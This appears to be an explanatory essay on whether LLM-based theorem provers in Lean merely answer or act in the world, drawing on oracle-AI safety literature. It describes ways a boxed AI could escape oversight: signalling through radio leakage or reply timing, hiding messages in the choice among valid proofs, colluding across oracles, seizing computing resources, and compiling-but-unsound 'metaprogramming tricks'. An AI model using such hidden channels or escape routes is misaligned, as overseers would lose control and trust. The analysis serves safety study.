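# Is automated proof search a form of acting in the world?

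## Automated proof search and the question it raises

Automated proof search uses computer programs, called provers, to find mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a second program can check every step. Most current provers run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Because a checker accepts or rejects whatever a prover returns, people often describe provers as systems that only produce answers, unlike robots, trading programs or AI agents with access to someone's email. How accurate that description is depends on what happens on the computer while the prover searches for a proof.

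### From a script to a verdict

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Lean, a proof assistant that is also a general programming language, is especially popular in work that combines AI and mathematics. It treats every statement as a type and every proof as an object of that type. Just as the number 3 has the type "natural number", a proof of a proposition q has the type q. Lean therefore checks a proof by checking that the object has the claimed type.

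Ebner, Ullrich and colleagues (2017), in *A Metaprogramming Framework for Formal Verification*, introduced Lean's tactics with a theorem of almost no content: if two propositions p and q both hold, then q holds. In present-day Lean one can write it like this:

```
theorem simple (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q := by
  assumption
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two propositions, along with a proof `hp` of the first and a proof `hq` of the second, and gives `q` as the conclusion. The proof script comes after `by` and here consists of one tactic. A tactic is a command that runs a program to transform what remains to be proved.

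*Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's language manual, divides the processing of a file into parsing, macro expansion, elaboration, kernel checking and compilation. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Macro expansion replaces shorthand with more basic syntax, but this theorem has no shorthand to replace. Lean then runs the tactics during elaboration. In the version that Ebner and colleagues printed, the `assumption` tactic goes through everything available at that point in the proof, one item at a time, working out each item's type and trying to match it with the goal. The type of `hp` is p, so it doesn't match. The type of `hq` is q, so the tactic uses it to close the goal. Even this one-word proof involves a small search, which can include a failed attempt.

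Elaboration leaves behind a proof term, the finished and fully explicit proof:

```
fun p q hp hq => hq
```

This term is a function that takes two propositions and a proof of each, and returns the second proof. Lean passes the term to its kernel, the small program that decides whether to accept a proof. The kernel works out the term's type, compares it with the statement, and accepts the theorem because they match. If a bug in the tactic had produced a term ending in `hp`, that term would have proved p instead of q, and the kernel would have rejected it. Lean compiles definitions into executable programs, but it doesn't compile this one because a proof leaves nothing to execute.

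Someone writing a Lean file can extend every stage before the kernel. New notation takes effect from the next command onwards. Macros are functions that Lean runs on the syntax. Tactics are metaprograms, which build or manipulate proofs and definitions. They are written in Lean itself, and an author can define one and use it on the next line, according to the front page of Lean's manual. Imported packages can also bring initialization code, which runs before Lean elaborates the first line of the file. The kernel runs none of these programs. It does compute, since it has to unfold definitions to compare types, and an author can construct a term that it never finishes checking. But it only checks the finished object it is given.

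Elaboration in Lean can perform IO, meaning operations that reach outside the running program, such as reading a file. According to Lean's developers, elaborators seldom use this access for side effects, except to communicate with external tools and solvers. Lean elaborates and checks a file one command at a time, and for each theorem the kernel checks the proof only after the tactic script has run.

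### What a prover adds

A human user of Lean writes a script, reads the error messages and tries again. A prover automates that loop. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple prover, AxProverBase, built to isolate the features that the leading systems share. A language model receives the theorem and writes a candidate, which is any proof script or single tactic that a prover tries. Lean compiles the candidate. If compilation fails, the error messages go into a memory module and the model uses them to write a new candidate. The model may also leave gaps in a script with the placeholder `sorry`. The system then reports what remains to be proved at each gap, so the model can build a proof piece by piece.

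A second language model reviews each candidate proof that compiles without gaps or extra axioms. It checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged and looks for "metaprogramming tricks", Requena and colleagues' term for code that compiles but doesn't completely prove the intended theorem. The proposing model can also have tools for searching Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, and the web, so it can send queries outside the computer before it has an answer to return.

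Requena and colleagues measured how much each part of a prover contributes, using 100 problems from a collection based on the Putnam undergraduate competition. They compared a model that wrote many independent proofs with the same model revising its proof after each error report from Lean. This feedback helped more than any other component, and independent attempts almost never proved the hardest theorems. Letting the model keep its own notes between attempts gave a further gain, and the search tools gave a smaller one. Lean therefore contributes during the search as well as checking the final proof. A candidate that fails halfway has still run up to that point, and much of a prover's success comes from using the results of failed attempts.

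AxProverBase writes whole proofs before compiling them. Other provers use tree search to build a proof line by line. The system tries a tactic, reads the remaining goals, and then picks the next tactic or goes back to an earlier branch. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal level on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents Lean as an "interactive environment" in which a system can learn. Lean is well suited to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, because its verdict on a proof can serve as the reward without a human grader.

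### The scale in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The results came from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service.

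The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. He also pointed out that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the paper. Lean checks a proof of the formal statement in the file, so someone still has to compare that statement with the one in the paper.

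Another case from 2026 is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked together for eleven days to turn a version of it into 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* puts the models' output at about six billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Some projects are even larger. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), mentions one of more than 50 million lines.

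The agents in the Fermat project did more than write text for someone to read later. Each one submitted proofs to a shared online platform, which compiled them and marked theorems as proved, and the agents queried the platform to see what to attempt next. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent set out in the last minutes to query the status of the final theorem every ten seconds. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

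Afterwards the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems away from the platform and ran the result through two outside checking tools, one of them a separate implementation of the kernel. A clean build reruns the tactics and takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. When Buzzard received the code, he put it in a sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach, because AI-generated code "can in theory delete all your files", as he wrote on Xena. He reported no such attempt. He took this precaution for compiling the script, a step many people would simply call checking the proof.

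### The answers-only view and the doubts about it

An answers-only system is meant to affect things outside it only through the answers it returns. Writers on AI safety have long discussed such systems, which they call oracles. There is a good case for counting provers among them. A user supplies a statement, and the prover searches for a proof by any method, perhaps failing millions of times, before it returns a script. Elaboration turns the script into a proof term, which the kernel accepts or rejects by the same rules wherever it came from. Nobody therefore has to trust the search, and anything new the machine has produced is in the proof, which people can inspect at leisure.

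This is right as an account of why the theorems are true. Lean's developers rely on the same reasoning when they write that "bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole". Errors in the kernel itself do turn up, but independent kernels can guard against them. The Fermat proof supports this reasoning, since the outside tools could confirm 13 million lines of machine-written code without any information about the agents that wrote it.

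The argument shows that the verdict does not depend on how the search went. To conclude that the search does nothing else, we must also assume that running a candidate changes nothing beyond the result it returns. The kernel cannot verify that assumption, because it checks the proof term only after the tactics have run. Lean's developers do not make the assumption either. Their guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may mislead the user or "compromise the system", and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution for people who receive such proofs, not evidence that provers often produce harmful code.

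Three facts about provers give grounds for doubting the answers-only view:

- Trying a candidate in Lean can run arbitrary code, so a proof attempt may affect files, processes or network connections on the host, the computer on which it runs.
- Developers train provers on real computers, and training that rewards success may also reward unintended ways of using those computers.
- Search consists of choosing a step, carrying it out and choosing the next one in the light of the result, and researchers call these steps actions.

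These facts bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first, whether proof search is acting at all, is mostly about concepts. Two people who agree on every event inside the computer can still answer it differently if they mean different things by "action". The second, whether proof search involves acting that matters for safety, depends on what a candidate can reach, what the prover has learned to do, and what harm could follow.

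Whether a prover acts and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. A tree-search prover that picks `assumption` for the small theorem above has taken an action in the technical sense, but nobody has reason to worry about it. A badly written tactic might fill a disk with temporary files and bring down a shared server, which would be a real safety failure, though few people would say that the prover had set out to do anything. We therefore cannot conclude that provers do not act because most proof attempts are harmless, or that they are dangerous because a paper on search uses the word "action".

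## What counts as only giving an answer

Calling a prover an answers-only system describes what its designers intended. A program built to return only proofs still qualifies even if a fault makes it fill the disk. Whether the answer really is its only influence is a separate question, and the phrase "only gives answers" conflates two different restrictions.

An output limit requires the system's answer to come from a fixed set, such as proofs of a given theorem, or yes and no. It does not restrict what the system changes outside itself while it computes. A process limit does, by allowing only a fixed set of outside changes up to the moment someone reads the answer. The strictest process limit allows no outside change at all. No physical computer meets it, since computing gives off heat and radio waves, but a looser limit can still be useful.

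Both limits depend on what we count as part of the system. If the system is only the model and Lean, AxProverBase's web searches reach outside it. In the Fermat project, each Claude agent affected something outside itself whenever it posted a proof to the shared platform, but if we count the agents and the platform as one system, those posts stayed inside it.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", a definition that counts answering as a way of acting. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) applied the word to narrower systems, including mathematical ones, and took an oracle to be a system that can influence the world only through its user. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that even a perfectly boxed AI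 can still affect the world through its answers.

### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about how much one would have to restrict a question-answering AI to make it safe. Arbital was a website of explanations, many of them about AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the page with others. In the dialogue, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for ways it could go wrong.

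Bob first argues that if the designers get the system's goals wrong, it may pursue something other than answering, and that "not doing anything except answering questions" is a hard goal to state formally. He adds that the restriction has a drawback, because an AI able to act in the world, which he calls a genie, might protect people from other, more dangerous AIs. An oracle that wrote the code for a genie would be as useful as the genie, but no easier to build safely.

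Alice responds with a process limit. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for the answers. Bob suggests that the system might send signals through stray radio waves from its own circuits, so she runs the system inside three layers of simulation and withholds any description of the hardware.

Bob then objects that the system could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice offers not to tell it about humans, and Bob replies that it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits. He objects that the timing of a reply can carry a message, so she fixes the timing as well.

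For a one-bit answer to be useful, the question must be very good. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its difficulties with AI. Bob asks how anyone could trust the reply. A system with bad goals could use that one bit to name the policy that leads to a hostile AI.

Alice's last design removes the need for trust. People choose the theorem in advance. The system looks for a proof in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and passes what it finds to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1. Thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt steel, then destroys the verifier, and nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work".

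The policy question and the final box both return one bit, but the final box is safer because a verifier limits when that bit can be 1. On the policy question, the system can return either value regardless of the truth. A sound verifier outputs 1 only for a valid proof, so the system cannot obtain a 1 for a statement that has no proof. It can still withhold a proof it could have given. A reader commenting on the Arbital page makes the same point, writing that a system that sometimes declines to answer "can cause trouble anyway".

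Bob thinks the box would be safe and useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. He grants that the box might put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, would gain perhaps a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up theorems, and it rarely knows in advance exactly which one it needs.

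Alice then proposes letting the system suggest theorems, for instance about the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors it has reason to trust. This makes Bob very worried, because a system that chooses which results about AI design to present has "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence the AIs that people build next. It could hide a trick in the framework that no reader would notice, even if every theorem in it were true.

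The page concludes that by the time a restriction provides real safety, the restricted AI often has no obvious use. One author wrote both parts of the dialogue, so it illustrates this pattern but is not evidence of how often it holds. Bob approves the "complete" system, with the sealed chamber and the layers of simulation still in place. Nothing in the conversation suggests that he would accept a one-bit answer from a machine connected to the internet.

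### How much an answer can carry

A system that can return any of N distinguishable answers conveys at most log₂ N bits with each answer. A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A thousand verdicts carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text. A 50-kilobyte proof script can carry much more, up to 400,000 bits.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alice's example. For comparison, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) contains the finished proof object as a file of 61,570,595,788 bytes, which compresses to 7,699,933,588 bytes.

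| What leaves the system | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 bit |
| A thousand verdicts | 1,000 bits |
| A 50-kilobyte proof script | 400,000 bits |
| The Riemann proof, compressed | about 62 billion bits |
| The Riemann proof, uncompressed | about 493 billion bits |

These figures are upper limits, and a prover usually has less freedom than this. Suppose people submit 1,000 theorems and the prover can prove 600 of them. It cannot get a verdict of 1 for the other 400, so it can vary at most 600 verdicts, or 600 bits.

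Armstrong and O'Rourke built one of their two designs on such a ceiling. They pessimistically assume that an oracle maximizes its reward, and that at least one possible output would lead to its release and earn it more reward than any other, so it would pick that output if given a free choice. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe, such as all messages shorter than the shortest one they think could do harm. Its reward must also depend only on the current question, or it could spread a harmful message over several harmless answers.

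Combining oracles brings the problem back. Suppose people trust messages of at most 5 bits, and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a safe list of 32, but nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people cannot check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles can collude on a message that neither could send alone. They propose splitting the question into parts that people can verify and settle one at a time. Mathematics suits this well because a checker can settle each lemma separately. The Fermat project checked its lemmas separately, but it did not keep its oracles separate, since its agents built on each other's work.

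Repeated yes-or-no questions can also extract a large amount of information. The same comment on Arbital likens the provability box to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Someone who wants the assignment can ask whether a solution begins with "true", fix the first value according to the answer, and then ask about the next. Similarly, 400,000 yes-or-no questions could extract a 50-kilobyte proof. The questions determine which proof comes out if the box always answers as well as it can, but a box that can withhold a "yes" can steer the questioner towards a different valid proof.

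### Choosing among valid proofs

A checker accepts every valid proof of a theorem, so it doesn't determine which one people will read. If a script has twenty places where either of two steps would work, it has 2²⁰ valid versions, and the choice among them can carry 20 bits of information. Variable names, lemma order and unnecessary steps add more. Most of this variation means nothing to a human reader, but another program that knew the encoding could read a message in it.

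Other choices change what people learn. A proof that a fast algorithm exists may include the algorithm, or it may only show that assuming there is none leads to a contradiction. Both proofs establish that the algorithm exists, but only the first gives readers an algorithm they can run. A proof can also introduce a definition that other researchers go on to use, which is how Bob's trick would get into the design of later AIs.

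Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with answers chosen for their effect on readers. Someone asks for a prediction o of a quantity F, such as a company's profit. Occasionally, and at random, an "erasure" happens. Nobody sees the prediction, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the prediction against it. The rest of the time the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. If E is the erasure event and I_E equals 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, the reward is

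R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the best expected score for an honest estimate. The oracle earns the most by setting o to E(F | E), the value to expect if nobody reads the prediction. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because whenever there are readers there is no reward.

They tested the idea with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction became public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company due to make 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. For the published forecast to come true, it would have had to be 10.5, which would be correct only because people read it. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be without a public forecast. Because it was designed to predict those profits, its forecasts were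 wrong once people had seen them.

A theorem is true or false whether or not anyone reads the proof, so a prover cannot make its answer come true by announcing it. This makes mathematics an unusually safe subject for an oracle. Training a prover on the checker's verdict alone, with no person reading the proofs, also resembles a permanent erasure, since persuading someone earns no reward. But Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the system cannot manipulate the automatic judge, and a prover built on a general language model may have had earlier training in which people rated its answers. A reward for validity also treats all valid proofs alike, so it gives no reason to expect one valid proof rather than another. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) traces self-fulfilling answers to an oracle's freedom in how to phrase them, and a prover has a great deal of that freedom.

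### The charge of uselessness in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof object. Checking the export runs none of the code in the original scripts, and one checker took three minutes and fifteen seconds. This part of the process comes close to Alice's verifier, since it takes in a finished proof and returns a verdict.

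Alice's box would have returned the verdict and burned the proof. Williams (2026) noted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They wanted a proof for the new ideas it would contain, which the box would have destroyed. The actual release has not yet given them much more than the box would have. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people can barely read the proof and that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. But Alpöge's announcement sketches part of the method, and mathematicians can go on studying the very large proof file.

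None of this refutes Bob, who had already conceded the benefit to mathematics and whose standard was saving the world from dangerous AI. But the proof did have consequences of the kind he cared about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky's concern is that the methods should also work on anything with a definite test, including improving AI. A single bit from Alice's box would have conveyed most of that warning. Forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, so they could have inferred from a 1 in November 2026 that a far more capable system already existed. However few messages a channel lets a system choose between, one of them can matter a great deal to someone who understands it.

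Cryptography offers a more practical test. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several encryption systems meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reported that the work came from unreleased Claude models. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that attacks some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time. For lattices of a fixed rank, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, far slower than exponential growth.

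The new algorithm does not break the current American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They gain security by adding components of a fixed size, n = 256, while the algorithm's advantage appears as n grows. The group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions. It still advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and to build systems that let them switch schemes quickly. It also urged standards bodies to approve more varied alternatives. Three days later NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards and told organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

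Mathematical answers from an AI had thus changed the advice experts give to governments and companies. A bare verdict would not have been enough, because the cryptographers had to see the algorithm itself to estimate the resources needed to run it. Bob's trade-off still holds in a weaker form. A detailed answer is more useful than a single bit, but it also gives the system that produced it more ways to affect what people do.

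### Consequences that pass through readers

Something can be necessary for an outcome without having brought it about. Without the models' results, the group would have had nothing to assess and so could not have given this advice. But the advice also depended on the researchers who posed the questions and the power company that kept the computers running.

What readers did with the results counts against crediting the model. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic shared the results with several of the cryptographers, who then worked to improve the attack and concluded that it does not threaten the standards. Official bodies also drew different conclusions. Britain's cybersecurity agency told organizations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*), while NIST called for faster migration. The comparison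 is imperfect because NIST was also responding to a report from the National Security Agency. A joint statement about separate, unpublished findings likewise recommends moving faster (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Even so, readers of the same lattice papers had real room for judgment.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack, found with Claude, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum reported that HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the attack became public, though its designers had been able to check the mathematics since June. Although the attack broke no system in use, the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classed the findings as an "AI Hazard"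 in an AI-generated explanation. That label means that AI contributed to a risk, but it doesn't settle whether withdrawing the scheme was something Claude did.

A better test is whether the effect on readers helped determine the answer. If a prover would have returned the same proof regardless of what people did with it, those who asked for the proof and those who used it are responsible for the consequences. If its policy favors one valid proof over another because of how readers will respond, the prover is influencing them, and the proof's correctness does not excuse this. The public accounts of the lattice and HAWK results contain no evidence of such a preference. The answers alone are unlikely to reveal one, since a system could produce the same proof with or without the preference.

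### The answers-only argument

With these distinctions in place, the full argument that a prover only gives answers runs as follows:

1. The designers intend the prover to influence things outside it only through the proof or verdict it returns.
2. A sound checker accepts or rejects a proof by rules that take no account of where it came from.
3. So the search, however it went, cannot get a false theorem accepted.
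4. Nothing outside the prover changes while it searches.
5. Any effects of the returned answer are the doing of the people who read it.
6. So the prover does nothing beyond giving an answer.

Premise 1 is true of many provers by design, and step 3 follows from premise 2. Premise 5 holds when effects on readers play no part in selecting the answer. The remaining premise, premise 4, is a limit on the process, and premises 1 to 3 do not support it.

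The small size of a prover's output is not enough to support premise 4. Suppose two provers each return a 1 for the Riemann hypothesis. One ran on a sealed machine, while the other broke into a data center to get more computing power and used it to find the same proof. Any argument based only on the output applies equally to both, so its conclusion is false for one of them. Williams recalls a more extreme case from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, even though its answer could fit in one bit.

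*Oracle AI*, a page on the Alignment Forum, presents an argument against the defence that answering is passive, like looking up a number in a table. There are many possible answers and few correct ones, so a system that finds a correct one must have some process for selecting it. Outside resources can also be useful to a system that gives very short answers, though a defender might deny this. How much computing power would help depends on how hard the question is, and one-bit questions include some of the hardest in mathematics. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, and a verdict of 1 contains no record of what any computer did in those six weeks.

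The defender can still support premise 4 with other evidence, such as a record of the files and network connections the prover used, or a demonstration that the machine could not reach anything else. The same evidence would support the premise equally well for a prover that returned 62 billion bits.

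## What counts as an action in a search algorithm

A prover may take thousands of what researchers call actions before it returns a proof. "Action" here is a technical term from reinforcement learning, and an action in that sense need not change anything outside the program. So these actions don't refute the premise that nothing outside the prover changes while it searches.

### States, actions and transitions

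The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, define it by five items, (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations that can arise.
- A is the set of actions.
- P is the transition function. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.
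- R gives the expected reward for each transition.
- γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The definition requires only that an action be something P can take as an input along with a state. An action might be a motor command for a robot, or a road on a stored map for a program that plans car journeys.

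Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, fill in these items for a prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. The state is the list of open goals, and the action is a Lean tactic. Lean supplies the transition by running the tactic and returning the goals that remain. Suppose we have proofs `hp` of p and `hq` of q, as in the small theorem about `assumption`, but now want to prove q ∧ p, meaning "q and p". Some possible transitions are:

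| State | Action | What Lean returns |
|---|---|---|
| q ∧ p | `assumption` | An error, since neither `hp` nor `hq` has this type |
| q ∧ p | `apply And.symm` | One goal, p ∧ q |
| q ∧ p | `constructor` | Two goals, q and p |
| q | `assumption` | No goals |
| p | `assumption` | No goals |

Unlike an action in an ordinary Markov decision process, the `constructor` step leads to two states, and the prover has to solve both. A finished proof is therefore a tree, and Kripner and Straka set the reward at −d, where d is the tree's depth. The proof that starts with `constructor` uses three tactics but has depth 2 and earns −2, because the two uses of `assumption` are on separate branches. The single tactic `exact ⟨hq, hp⟩` also proves the theorem and earns −1. Repeating `apply And.symm` would only swap the two halves back and forth, and NanoProof discards any tactic that returns to a goal already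 on the path. In one typical run, this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

The formal state leaves out almost everything about the computer. It lists the goals but not the files on the disk, or even all of Lean's own memory. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) reports a mild form of this problem in a prover that treats two states as equivalent if their goals and available hypotheses match. A tactic should then have equivalent results in both, but `aesop`, a tactic that runs its own search, can break this rule because it relies on other information inside Lean. The formal state would also leave out any change a tactic made to the host computer.

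### One search, step by step

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. People first translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest. Some solutions took up to three days. A separate system solved the geometry problem.

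The prover has an actor, which proposes tactics, and a critic, which estimates how much of the proof remains. In NanoProof's version of the design, one network does both jobs. The search starts with a tree that contains only the theorem, and it repeats three phases:

1. Selection: starting from the theorem, the search follows the most promising tactics it has tried so far until it reaches a state to expand.
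2. Expansion: the actor proposes tactics for that state, and Lean runs them immediately. The search discards those that fail and adds the results of the others to the tree.
3. Backpropagation: the critic's estimates for the new states update the estimates for every state on the path back to the theorem.

Selection has to balance tactics that look good against tactics that the search has barely explored. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the rule for their prover Reap, an open system inspired by AlphaProof. When the search is choosing between tactics, the score of a tactic a comes to

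score(a) = γᵏ + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n)

Here k is the estimated number of steps left after the tactic, and π(a) is the weight the policy initially gave the tactic. N is the number of times the search has visited the current state, n is the number of times it has followed this tactic from that state, and c sets the importance of exploring. If the search has never followed the tactic from that state, the first term is zero.

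For example, take γ = 0.9, c = 1 and N = 16, with three tactics to choose from:

| Tactic | π(a) | n | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `simp` | 0.6 | 11 | 4 | 0.66 + 0.20 = 0.86 |
| `ring_nf` | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97 |
| `norm_num` | 0.2 | 0 | unknown | 0 + 0.80 = 0.80 |

The search follows `ring_nf`, even though the policy originally ranked `simp` first. If the estimates stay the same, `norm_num` will have the highest score after five more visits to `ring_nf`, and the search will turn to it. Lean has already run all three tactics once, since a tactic enters the tree only after it has run successfully. The score determines which of the resulting states the search develops further.

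When a tactic leaves several separate goals, the search goes to the one that looks hardest. The tactic is useful only if every goal has a proof, so it makes sense to find out early if one doesn't. The Harmonic Team compares this to a two-player game where one side picks the best tactic and the other picks the goal most likely to defeat it.

A chess program searches for a while, then plays a move it cannot take back. Provers such as AlphaProof and Reap carry out a single search for each theorem and can return to any earlier state. AlphaProof therefore keeps proposing new tactics for states it visits often, in case the first batch did not include one that works. Each node in Reap's tree holds a saved copy of the proof state so that Lean can restore it. This restores Lean's record of the proof, but not the state of the rest of the computer.

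Once Reap has found a complete set of steps, it restores the original theorem, replays the steps and has Lean check the result. The tactics in the final proof have therefore run at least twice, and many others have run without contributing to it. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 244 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each and up to 8,192 passes through the tree per attempt, for a maximum of almost 64 million passes. The test took about three hours on 32 graphics processors and 800 processor cores, and Reap solved 79.9% of the problems.

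### Writing the whole proof at once

Other provers write a complete script before Lean runs any of it. Kripner and Straka call them execution-agnostic, because no feedback from Lean guides the individual steps. To choose the tenth tactic, a model has to predict what goals Lean would produce after running the first nine.

This approach can work very well. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover, a large system built on a language model, solved 99.6% of the miniF2F competition problems, while their own much smaller prover solved 50.8%. However, Seed-Prover also uses Lean's feedback heavily, so it is not a pure example of this approach. The two methods are easy to combine, as in AxProverBase, which revises whole scripts in response to Lean's errors.

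In reinforcement learning terms, we can treat a whole proof script as one action, with the theorem as the state and a transition that ends in either a proof or an error. But if the script contains twenty tactics, Lean still has to run them after the script is written to find out whether it works.

Tree searches also differ in how much each step contains. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a range from a single Lean tactic to an entire proof sketch. In Aristotle, an action is a piece of text that Lean will run. It may contain several tactics, as well as comments in ordinary language. The hidden reasoning the model does before writing each action does not count as an action.

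The number of actions is therefore a poor guide to how much computing a search involves. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led Reap's model to build proofs in fewer steps. The model got better at finding useful intermediate results, but it also put more operations and more calls to automated solvers into each step. If we counted only actions, we would conclude that the trained model was doing less, even though Lean now did more work for each action.

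### From choosing actions to acting

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning suggests a short argument against the answers-only view:

1. A prover's search chooses actions and carries them out.
2. Anything that chooses actions and carries them out is acting.
3. So a prover acts while it searches.

The argument equivocates on "action". Premise 1 is true if an action is an input to a transition function. Premise 2 sounds right because we normally use the word for things like opening a door or sending an email. The conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises.

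If "action" has its technical meaning throughout, premise 2 is false. A satnav can treat junctions as states and roads as actions. It chooses a road, looks up where it leads, and repeats this thousands of times while the car stays in the driveway. If "action" has its everyday meaning throughout, premise 2 may well be true, but premise 1 assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, so anyone who doubts that provers act in the everyday sense will reject that premise.

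The name we give a prover's tactics cannot settle whether the prover acts. We could call them "inference steps", or "edges" because they connect the states in a search tree, and the prover would run the same code. Similarly, a program can delete files even if its designers never describe anything it does as an action.

A better version of the argument avoids equivocation by leaving the word out. Trying a tactic runs code on a real computer, and that code might change something outside the prover. But like the process limit, this version depends on where we draw the boundary of the prover.

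Reinforcement learning separates the agent that chooses from the environment that responds, but designers can put the boundary in different places. During training, NanoProof runs its neural network and Lean on separate sets of machines, so every tactic crosses a network connection before it runs. Reap's search, by contrast, is itself a Lean tactic, which runs inside Lean and calls out to the neural network for suggestions. The formal descriptions of the two systems are very similar, but "the environment" is a separate server in NanoProof and the program that hosts the search in Reap. To find out whether a tactic affects anything outside the prover, we have to look at how the programs and machines are actually arranged.

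### Computations as actions

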